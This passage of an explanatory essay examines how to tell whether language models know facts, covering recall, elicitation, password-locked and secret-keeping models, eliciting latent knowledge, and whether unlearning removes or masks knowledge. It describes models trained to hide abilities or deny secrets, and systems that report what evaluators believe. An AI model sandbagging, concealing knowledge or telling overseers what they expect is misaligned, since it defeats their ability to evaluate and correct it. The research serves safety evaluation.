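| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the definitions, because one success is enough for encoding and one failure is enough to rule out knowledge. Suppose a model passes each of two encoding questions for 80% of facts and each of four knowledge questions for 93%. If the results were independent, it would encode 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²) but know only 75% (0.93⁴), even though it found the knowledge questions easier. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. GPT-5 also failed the direct questions for 17% of the facts it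 encoded, so requiring both directions doesn't explain the whole gap.

The passages used to test encoding may also help a model guess the answers. Calderon and colleagues chose facts the passage shouldn't give away, and the smallest model's 85% failure rate suggests the answers weren't obvious. But a stronger model can make better guesses from the same 100 words. Running the test on pages about events after a model's training ended would be a useful check, because any success would have to come from guessing.

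Under these definitions, Jack doesn't know who lives in 23-H, because he can't answer the question in one direction. That seems too strict for ordinary speech, but it is a reasonable requirement for a reference tool whose users may ask in either direction.

### The reversal curse

Language models often have Jack's problem, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse after finding that models trained on "A is B" often couldn't answer "What is B?" Calderon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 12 of the 13 models they tested. When GPT-5 answered without thinking first, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded if the questions were direct and 74% if they were reversed.

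On multiple-choice questions, the difference disappeared. Nine of the models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions and had trouble only recalling it.

Another explanation is that the model uses only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes "Oasis" as an option, so the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to the club. Similarly, Jack could pick his neighbor's name out of a list by recalling where each person lives. Success on these questions shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored the link in both directions.

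Thinking might help for the same reason, since a model can list some bands and check each one. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2.

### Why thinking helps a model remember

In the models trained to reason in writing, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts it hadn't encoded, the figure was 5% to 20%. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models find encoded facts. They argue that if it mainly helped models infer or guess, whether a fact was encoded should matter less. But a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

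Elga and Rayo show how this can happen in people with a puzzle that asks whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to search for an answer, although they already know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in language models. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which needed no chain of deductions. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

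The filler contains no facts, so it can't have taught the model anything. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which suggests that the extra length gave the network more computation for retrieving the answer. On the first set of questions, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

Related facts helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning off. The model was right again, but when filler of similar length replaced the facts, it gave another wrong answer. The same pattern held across both sets of questions.

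False hints in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the first set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared answers to the same question.

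They also found that reasoning made models more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts. That measure is weaker evidence of knowledge, because more varied guesses would raise it too. However, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking increased consistency in models trained to reason, so varied guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Even a model that reasons by default may not show everything it can recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. They conclude that, by default, the models don't reason in the way that best helps recall, and that further training can improve this reasoning. So if a model fails to recall something after one kind of reasoning, that is limited evidence that the information is missing.

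A model that answers correctly after thinking didn't necessarily know the answer beforehand. Someone who takes a minute to remember a neighbor's name knew it all along, but someone who takes a minute to multiply 37 by 43 probably didn't know the product until they had worked it out. The distinction is clearest for arbitrary facts, such as names, which nobody can derive from general principles.

### When asking becomes teaching

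In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates tries to show that an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry already knows it. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides would be if the square had twice the area. The boy says four feet, which would make the area four times as large. He then says three feet, which gives nine square feet instead of eight. Socrates draws the diagonal and asks more questions, many of which need only a "yes" or a small number, until the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area. Socrates says that he taught the boy nothing and only helped him to recollect.

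One objection is that Socrates asked leading questions. He introduced the diagonal, and the boy might have agreed to whatever came next. Or the boy may have worked out the answer from the steps Socrates gave him, without having known it before.

Elicitation raises the same doubt when it supplies new text or changes the weights. A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have had the information all along or may have learned it from the fine-tuning. The same question comes up when brief retraining brings back information that a developer tried to remove. Three controls can help distinguish these cases.

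One control is to train or prompt the model only with questions other than the ones being tested. A model can't learn who lives in 23-H from demonstrations about the capitals of Europe. This works well for unrelated facts but less well for skills, because practice on some algebra problems can teach a method that solves others. Researchers also have to make sure the examples don't imply the answer or share a pattern with it, such as the right option always being the longest.

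Another check, also used in the test for masked dispositions, is to give the same treatment to a model that never had the information. Ideally the two models would differ only in that information, but this is hard to arrange unless the researchers train both.

The third control is to limit the amount of training data. Suppose a model seems to have lost 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally plausible answers. Specifying one answer takes about 10 bits (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024), so specifying all of them takes about 10,000 bits. If training that supplies 100 bits brings back most of the answers, most of the information must already have been in the weights. The control is nearly useless for one fact, because a single sentence can supply the 10 bits.

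Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a way to measure how much a model learns from its training examples. An answer to which the model gives probability *P* costs −log₂ *P* bits, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and one with 0.25 costs 2 bits. Let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be the cost of the *i*th training answer just before the model trains on it, and let *L* be the average cost of answers to new questions once training is over. The excess description length is

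$$EDL = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose that a model starts by giving each answer to a set of yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 1 bit per answer, and that training on 100 questions lowers its average loss to 0.1 bits. If the loss falls to 0.1 bits right after the first question, the total excess above that final level is 0.9 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100 questions, the excess is 45 bits. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

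A single example can have such a large effect because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one demonstration shows which kind of answer is wanted. A few examples may also only correct a badly placed threshold, as with the model that always answered YES.

Donoway and colleagues describe two checks on the measure. When researchers assigned the training answers at random, the excess fell to almost zero, because nothing the model memorized helped with new questions. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, learning a later task that used the skill took 10 to 100 times less information, and the results looked like elicitation instead of teaching. The second check matters more here because it creates a model known to have the skill and compares it with one not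 known to have it.

Two studies suggest that elicitation can require very little. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap. Neither result defines knowledge. Donoway and colleagues say their measure tracks how much a model's predictions improve, not whether the model understands anything. The measure also depends on the training method, so comparisons should keep that method fixed.

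### Models built to hide what they know

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need models that they know contain hidden information. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, they imitated a much weaker model. For example, a programming model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. Since the password restores the stronger performance, the training hid the ability without removing it.

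The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and math, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so this result passes the test of limited data. On multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information.

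Fine-tuning on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. In math, training on problems of one difficulty level recovered performance on the other levels.

When the demonstrations came from a weak model, performance stayed below what the password produced, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Rewarding right answers without demonstrations often worked, but it did poorly on math, where the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward.

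Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to undo. In a small experiment with artificial functions, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, although they still needed little.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a new way of making such models. Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities best. Putting demonstrations in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer for it both worked moderately well. Changing the model's hidden states directly wasn't effective.

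In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid facts instead of abilities. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but wouldn't reveal them. The third gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The word and the gender never appeared explicitly in the training data, so the models had to infer them.

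The most effective methods made the model continue a text. The researchers started its answer with words such as "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. With these methods, a second, smaller language model guessed the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The methods worked much less well for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but asking for the word in another language helped.

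The researchers also gave the guessing model information from the secret-keeping model's hidden states, which often helped when the secret-keeping model was answering ordinary questions. As a control, they took the same information from the original model, before it had learned the secret. This gave almost no help, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The hidden states therefore revealed something the secret-keeping model had learned, and the guessing model wasn't simply finding clues in the question.

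These models are all artificial test cases, and their secrets come from a single round of fine-tuning. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests similar methods on a more natural case, models that withhold true information on sensitive topics because of how their developers trained them.

### When nobody can check the answer

In these experiments, the researchers knew the secret or the right answer, so they could tell whether elicitation had worked. Elicitation is hardest when a model knows something that the people questioning it don't. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it knows. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking.

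Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An honest answer can be wrong, as when a football referee trusts a mistaken assistant and calls an onside player offside.

Their main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but the reports don't include that. They can check an answer about rainfall against the report, but for sunshine they have to rely on their own best guess.

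Suppose the developers assume every dry day was sunny, which happens to be true throughout the training data. One system learns to report its own best estimate of whether the sun was shining, and another learns to report what the developers would guess. Both give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same marks. Now suppose a new day is dry but overcast, which both systems can recognize from the low temperature. The first system reports that the sun wasn't shining, but the second reports that it was, because that is what the developers would believe.

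Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. Their impossibility theorem applies to training strategies that don't distinguish between systems that do equally well in training. It shows that such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training but would make one in some other situation. Perfect feedback during training doesn't prevent this, because both systems fit it.

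The problem is worse when feedback is imperfect. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, honest answers lose marks whenever the evaluator is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every sufficiently capable system is an evaluation simulator.

These proofs make the simplifying assumption that the systems are "robustly capable", meaning they choose the best possible policy however conditions change, which no real model does. They also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them. A real system might have no concept that matches "sunshine", and then it would be unclear what an honest answer was. Finally, the proofs cover only questions about the value of one variable, such as whether the sun was shining, and not questions about causes.

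The impossibility theorem shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator. It doesn't establish how likely that is, and training could still produce an honest system. Actual training methods could favor one system over another for reasons that don't affect its marks, such as how easy it is to learn, but whether they would favor honesty is an empirical question. The password-locked models give some reason for optimism, because training them on easier math problems also unlocked their ability to solve harder ones. But those models had been trained to imitate a weaker model, not to predict an evaluator's mistakes.

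Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use feedback from tools that read a model's internal states, in addition to its answers. Such tools might distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator even when both give the same answer, although a probe trained on human labels may detect the labelers' views instead of the model's. Better measurements would also help. A sunshine recorder would let the developers check the answers about sunshine, although there would always be other questions they couldn't check.

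This limits how we can use the elicitation view in practice. A researcher can conclude that demonstrations bring out Model 4's knowledge because she already knows the answer is R. If she didn't, she would see only that the model now gave an answer instead of saying "I do not know". To trust that answer, she would have to rely on how well the same demonstrations worked on questions she could check.

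## Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Elicitation is also the natural way to check a developer's claim that a model has forgotten something. Developers want models to forget some information because training text from the web includes copyrighted books, private details about people, and technical material that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen information, ideally without making the model worse at anything else. Whether the information is gone depends on what counts as the model having it.

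### How developers make a model forget

Researchers call the material they want a model to lose the forget set and the material they want it to keep the retain set. There are four main methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. A common version called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, which limits the damage to everything else.
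- Preference-style objectives, such as NPO (negative preference optimization), lower the probability of unwanted answers relative to what the original model gave them. The pressure fades as those answers become rare.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the hidden states. It trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces hidden states close to a random vector, while those for other text stay much as they were.
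- Retraining starts again from scratch without the forget set.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute, so the other methods try to get the same result with less. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), notes that it is hard to verify whether these methods delete knowledge or only suppress a behavior. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's outputs on test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

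### The retrained model as a standard of not knowing

If a model is retrained without the forget set, anything it gets right about that material comes from somewhere else. This makes it the natural standard for a model that lacks the information. Training involves chance, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) takes the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce as its standard.

By this standard, the right score on "forgotten" questions may be well above zero. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), the retrained model answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, because it could infer some answers from the retained data. A model whose accuracy was pushed down to 40% would behave less like one that had never seen the data, even though the unlearning would look more thorough. Matching the retrained model's score isn't enough to meet the standard. Of 170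 unlearned models that still worked properly, 132 moved closer to the retrained model in their scores, but 159 moved further from it in their hidden states.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) sets a different goal, which is to remove supporting facts as well as the target fact. A model that forgets "Anna was born in Lima" but keeps "Anna was born in the capital of Peru" can still work out where she was born. Removing both sentences makes sense for protecting Anna's privacy, but it goes beyond making the model ignorant of the forget set, since a model retrained without the first sentence could make the same inference.

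For facts that nobody could infer, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the right answer, θ the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. A model that always avoids 1948 would fail this test, because its avoidance gives the answer away.

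### The worst of many answers

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which shows only one answer from the distribution. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone asks the same question many times. They give each answer a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer in *k* independent draws:

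$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Drawing *k* answers once and taking the highest score would give a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* (200 in their experiments) and average the highest score over every possible group of *k*. Sort the scores from lowest, *s*<sub>(1)</sub>, to highest, *s*<sub>(n)</sub>. The score in position *j* is the highest in its group when the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *j* − 1 positions below it, so the average is

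$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{j-1}{k-1}\, s_{(j)}$$

A bracket with one number above another is the number of ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number. Suppose four answers have scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and *k* is 2. Of the six possible pairs, one has a highest score of 0, two have a highest score of 0.5 and three have a highest score of 1, so the average highest score is 4/6, or about 0.67. The formula gives the same result: (1 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/6 = 0.67. For *k* = 1, the estimate is the average of all four scores, 0.375.

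The researchers applied this measure to three benchmarks:

- TOFU has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A model learns all of them by fine-tuning, then has to forget 20 authors. An answer scores 1 if it implies the right answer and 0 otherwise.
- MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news articles. The score is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response.
- WMDP has multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The study used the biology part, and scored both the option chosen and free written answers.

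Leakage rose steeply with the number of draws. These are the TOFU results at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. (BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as nested problems.)

| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
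| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Leakage depended heavily on the decoding rule. On TOFU, it hardly rose with more draws when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, because that setting cuts off the less probable tokens. On MUSE-News, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one draw to 0.94 with 128, almost as high as the original model's 0.97. On WMDP, a model unlearned with RMU leaked almost nothing in free answers under low randomness, but clearly leaked under high randomness.

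After unlearning with NPO on WMDP, the model wrote gibberish when it had to answer freely. Its multiple-choice accuracy alone made the unlearning look successful, because it was 26% at every setting and guessing gives 25%. When "Sorry, I don't know the answer" was added as an option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

An average over samples can hide these changes. For one model on TOFU, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding, and the average leak rate with sampling was almost the same, at 20.5%. But questions that hadn't leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, and questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

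Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide an illusion of forgetting. That conclusion is too strong for TOFU. The retrained model never saw the 20 authors, who don't exist outside the benchmark, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622. The increase must come from guessing, with some help from the wording of the questions and perhaps from grading errors.

The retrained model's score therefore serves as the baseline for guessing at each number of draws. With 128 draws, the original model scores 0.264 above this baseline and NPO scores 0.123 above it, so NPO keeps about half of the original's advantage. With one draw, NPO keeps about a third. GradDiff keeps around 80% in both cases, and BLUR-NPO falls below the baseline.

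### Bus route 669

One MUSE-News question asks which number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route to the seaside town of Hel. The right answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model produced meaningless strings of letters and digits. But at least one of its 64 samples gave 669, as did at least one sample from each of three unlearned models.

Euronews (2023) reported that the bus company chose the number by turning the last 6 upside down. A model that has read "666" in the question might well guess a similar number. If it chose at random among the other nine numbers from 660 to 669, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 draws was right. If it gave 669 only 2% of the time, the chance would still be 73%. But if it chose at random among all 900 three-digit numbers, the chance would be only 7%. How strong the leak is as evidence therefore depends on which numbers the model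 would guess from.

The retrained model also correctly answered "100 gigabytes" to a question about a data theft and "11,000" to one about job cuts at Vodafone. The first is a round number and easy to guess. The second is harder to guess, but an article in the retain set might have mentioned it. Either way, the model didn't learn these answers from the forget set.

Leak@k also relies on a grader who knows the right answer. Someone who reads 64 answers without knowing the new bus number can't tell that 669 is right, unless it appears more often than the others. But if a person can check each answer, for example by trying a password, a lucky guess does as much harm as a remembered fact. Leak@k can therefore be a good measure of risk even where it is a poor measure of knowledge.

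### Training a model against its own leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose RULE, a method that searches for leaks and trains against them. It starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. On TOFU, it then samples 20 answers to each question in the forget set, adds to the forget set those that reveal the right answer, and runs unlearning again. It also samples answers to the retain questions and adds the good ones to the retain set. The whole cycle runs three times and takes about two hours.

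When RULE was combined with GradDiff on TOFU, leakage rose from 0.001 with one draw to 0.041 with 128. The score on the retained authors was 0.397, slightly better than the original model's 0.369. RULE combined with NPO did much worse on MUSE-News, where leakage rose from 0.15 to 0.68 and the score on retained questions was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the original model.

Much of this gap may come from the training questions. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same questions that the test uses, but for MUSE-News the researchers generated new questions from the articles and checked that none overlapped with the test. The TOFU result may therefore show mainly that RULE can block particular questions, though the two experiments also used different models and scores.

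RULE's 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622. If an ignorant model gives the right answer at least once in 128 draws on 62% of questions, a model that almost never does isn't behaving like an ignorant one. It may have learned to give vague replies to those questions, which requires recognizing the questions but not knowing the answers. Or it may give specific replies that avoid the right answer, in which case its weights still carry information about what that answer is. A forced choice could help distinguish these cases, since a model that picks the right option less often than chance must have some information about it.

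Scores that compare a model with the retrained one can also be misleading. TOFU's own score, forget quality, makes this comparison using a reference answer for each question, and higher is better. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that one unlearned model scored −5.03 with paraphrased reference answers but −31.05 with the original wording. The score before unlearning was −20.73, so the first result suggested a large improvement even though the model still completely reproduced the answers it was supposed to forget.

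### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can reveal hidden facts without teaching them to the model. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some of the facts wouldn't help anyone guess the rest. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. If the model's accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include those facts.

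"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests whether a model still holds unlearned facts by retraining it on some of them and then testing it on others that can't be guessed from the first set. The facts came from the years of historical events, general exam questions and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the model had learned all of them in its initial training. The paper tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, RMU (which disrupts the model's internal activations on the targeted material), and training on wrong answers. After every method, the model recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

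That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovered to 52.8%, the ratio would be 88%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the information would still be there.

The result was different for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, models unlearned with those two methods did little better after retraining than one that had never been taught the birthdays, so the methods may have removed the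 facts.

TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, success on TOFU might not carry over to facts from initial training, which are the ones most developers want to remove.

Researchers checked whether retraining could reveal well-hidden facts by building a model that certainly still had them. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

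The test still can't prove that information is absent. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming.

Many other relearning tests train on the forget set, which makes them harder to interpret. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method whose leakage on one TOFU test was 0.010, compared with 0.615 for the next best, but the method did worse when the researchers trained the model on the forget set again. The forget set contains the answers, so the model may have relearned them from that training.

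When an unlearned model recovers knowledge after further training, giving the same training to a model retrained without the forgotten data can show how much of the recovery is new learning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO recovered quickly. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators on two datasets. After the same further training, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

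Slow recovery can also mean that a model is broken. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama model regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU, while some other models regained little because their general behavior had already collapsed.

### Four verdicts on one unlearned model

Two studies, one by Reisizadeh and colleagues and one by Deeb and Roger, tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, after it had been trained with RMU to unlearn material covered by WMDP. Their results can be used to compare the four accounts of knowledge.

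| Account | Evidence | Verdict on the unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | Almost no leakage in free answers under low randomness | Mostly does not know |
| Whole distribution | Leakage rises with more draws under high randomness | Knows to some degree, if the rise exceeds guessing |
| Hidden states | Probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy | No sign of knowledge |
| Elicitation | Retraining on other facts recovers most of the lost accuracy | Knows most of them |

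The second verdict is uncertain because the study had no retrained version of Zephyr to show how much of the leakage was guessing. The third relies on a general remark by Deeb and Roger about RMU models, and a better probe might find more.

The last two verdicts can both be right about their own evidence. RMU scrambles the hidden states when the unwanted topic comes up, so a probe can recover little from them. The weights that used to produce the answers can remain, and retraining can stop the scrambling. An account based on hidden states alone would therefore miss information that may still be in the weights. RMU acts as a mask relative to the weights, but it is closer to a fink relative to the hidden states, because the question itself causes the useful pattern to disappear.

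*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite combination. Editing removed a secret from a test model's answers, but a probe could still read it perfectly from the model's hidden states. One step of training on the secret brought it back, although the unedited model also needed only two steps to reach the same level. Fifty steps of training that didn't involve the secret left its probability below 0.003. The hidden states and the answers therefore gave conflicting evidence about whether the model still had the secret.

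### Models that never learned the material

The clearest way to make a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

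Someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest option, so the researchers discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model scores each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models performed at chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

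Two other results are better evidence about knowledge because they don't depend on how fast a model learns. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the hidden states for unwanted topics. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. That text can't have taught the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had it.

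In the other experiment, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could use the passage, but those that also had circuit breaking often couldn't. A model doesn't need to know an answer already to find it in a passage, so a model that fails this test has something blocking its use of the information.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless test case. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A probe on its hidden states still distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model, but it was much worse at separating neurology from infectious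 disease. Recognizing a topic therefore takes far less information than knowing about it, so a probe that detects the topic is no evidence that unlearning failed.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) shows why slow relearning is a poor measure of ignorance. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents from the training data and also took occasional gradient ascent steps on some of the removed documents throughout training. They then measured how much text from medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with 1 billion weights trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU after training raised this to 0.15 million, and adding gradient ascent during training raised it to 2.09 million.

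Relearning time is a flawed measure of how much a model doesn't know. The suppressed model took twenty times as long to learn the material as the filtered model, which had seen hardly any of it. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in knowledge, because filtering misses some medical text and suppression may counteract what the model learns from it. But suppression can also make a model harder to teach. The filtered model caught up after training on 0.10 million tokens, which can't have replaced the contents of the roughly 4 billion that the filter removed, so it probably caught up mostly by learning the style of medical papers.

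Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make a related objection to O'Brien and colleagues' results. They rewrote the released models' weights so that the models gave the same outputs but responded differently to training. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions it was training on, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rewriting, the filtered model reached 58.5%. They also built a simple model that has no information about the right answers but learns them in a single step.

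They conclude that the resistance of the filtered models is an artifact of how the weights are written. This is a serious problem for using filtering as a security guarantee, but a smaller one for the claim that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because accuracy on training questions shows how quickly a model learns answers it is given. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. The filtered models also scored at chance before fine-tuning, and training on unrelated text did not raise their scores; neither result depends on how quickly they learn.

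### Masked, weakened or removed

The case that unlearning only masks knowledge is strongest for facts learned in initial training. Retraining a model on some of these facts brings back others that were not in the retraining data, and training on unrelated text can undo circuit breaking. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that this happens because existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in the hidden states, which further training easily restores, and leave the minor ones almost untouched.

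That paper also supports the view that unlearning can weaken knowledge. When its method targeted the minor directions, less of the knowledge came back. Recovery is often incomplete with other methods too. On TOFU, the model unlearned with NPO had a smaller advantage over the retrained model than the original model did. On the account that identifies knowledge with the whole distribution, a lower chance of the right answer is less knowledge, regardless of what later training might restore.

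The way we ordinarily talk about forgetting gives this view some support. Adults who studied French at school may relearn it faster than beginners learn it, but we still say they have forgotten it. Fast relearning of the same words is therefore compatible with having lost them. But if an hour spent on the French words for food also brought back the words for furniture, that would suggest the furniture words had not been lost. Deeb and Roger found something like this in language models.

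Some unlearning may remove knowledge altogether. After two of the methods Deeb and Roger tested, a model's accuracy on birthdays it had learned through fine-tuning was close to that of a model that had never learned them. Those who reject intrinsic masks would say that any unlearned model that no longer answers has lost its disposition to answer, but a developer can't learn from this what someone could recover from the model's weights.

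On current evidence, the common unlearning methods mostly mask facts learned in initial training, and some can remove facts added by fine-tuning. Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The following measurements can help distinguish the three possibilities in a new case.

| Measurement | Masked | Weakened | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, compared with a retrained model given the same number of draws | Can be above, equal or below | Somewhat above | About equal |
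| Accuracy after retraining on other facts | Close to the original model's | Between the two controls | Close to that of a model never taught the facts |
| Accuracy after training on unrelated text | May rise sharply | Little change | No change |
| Accuracy when the prompt contains the answer | May stay low | High | High |

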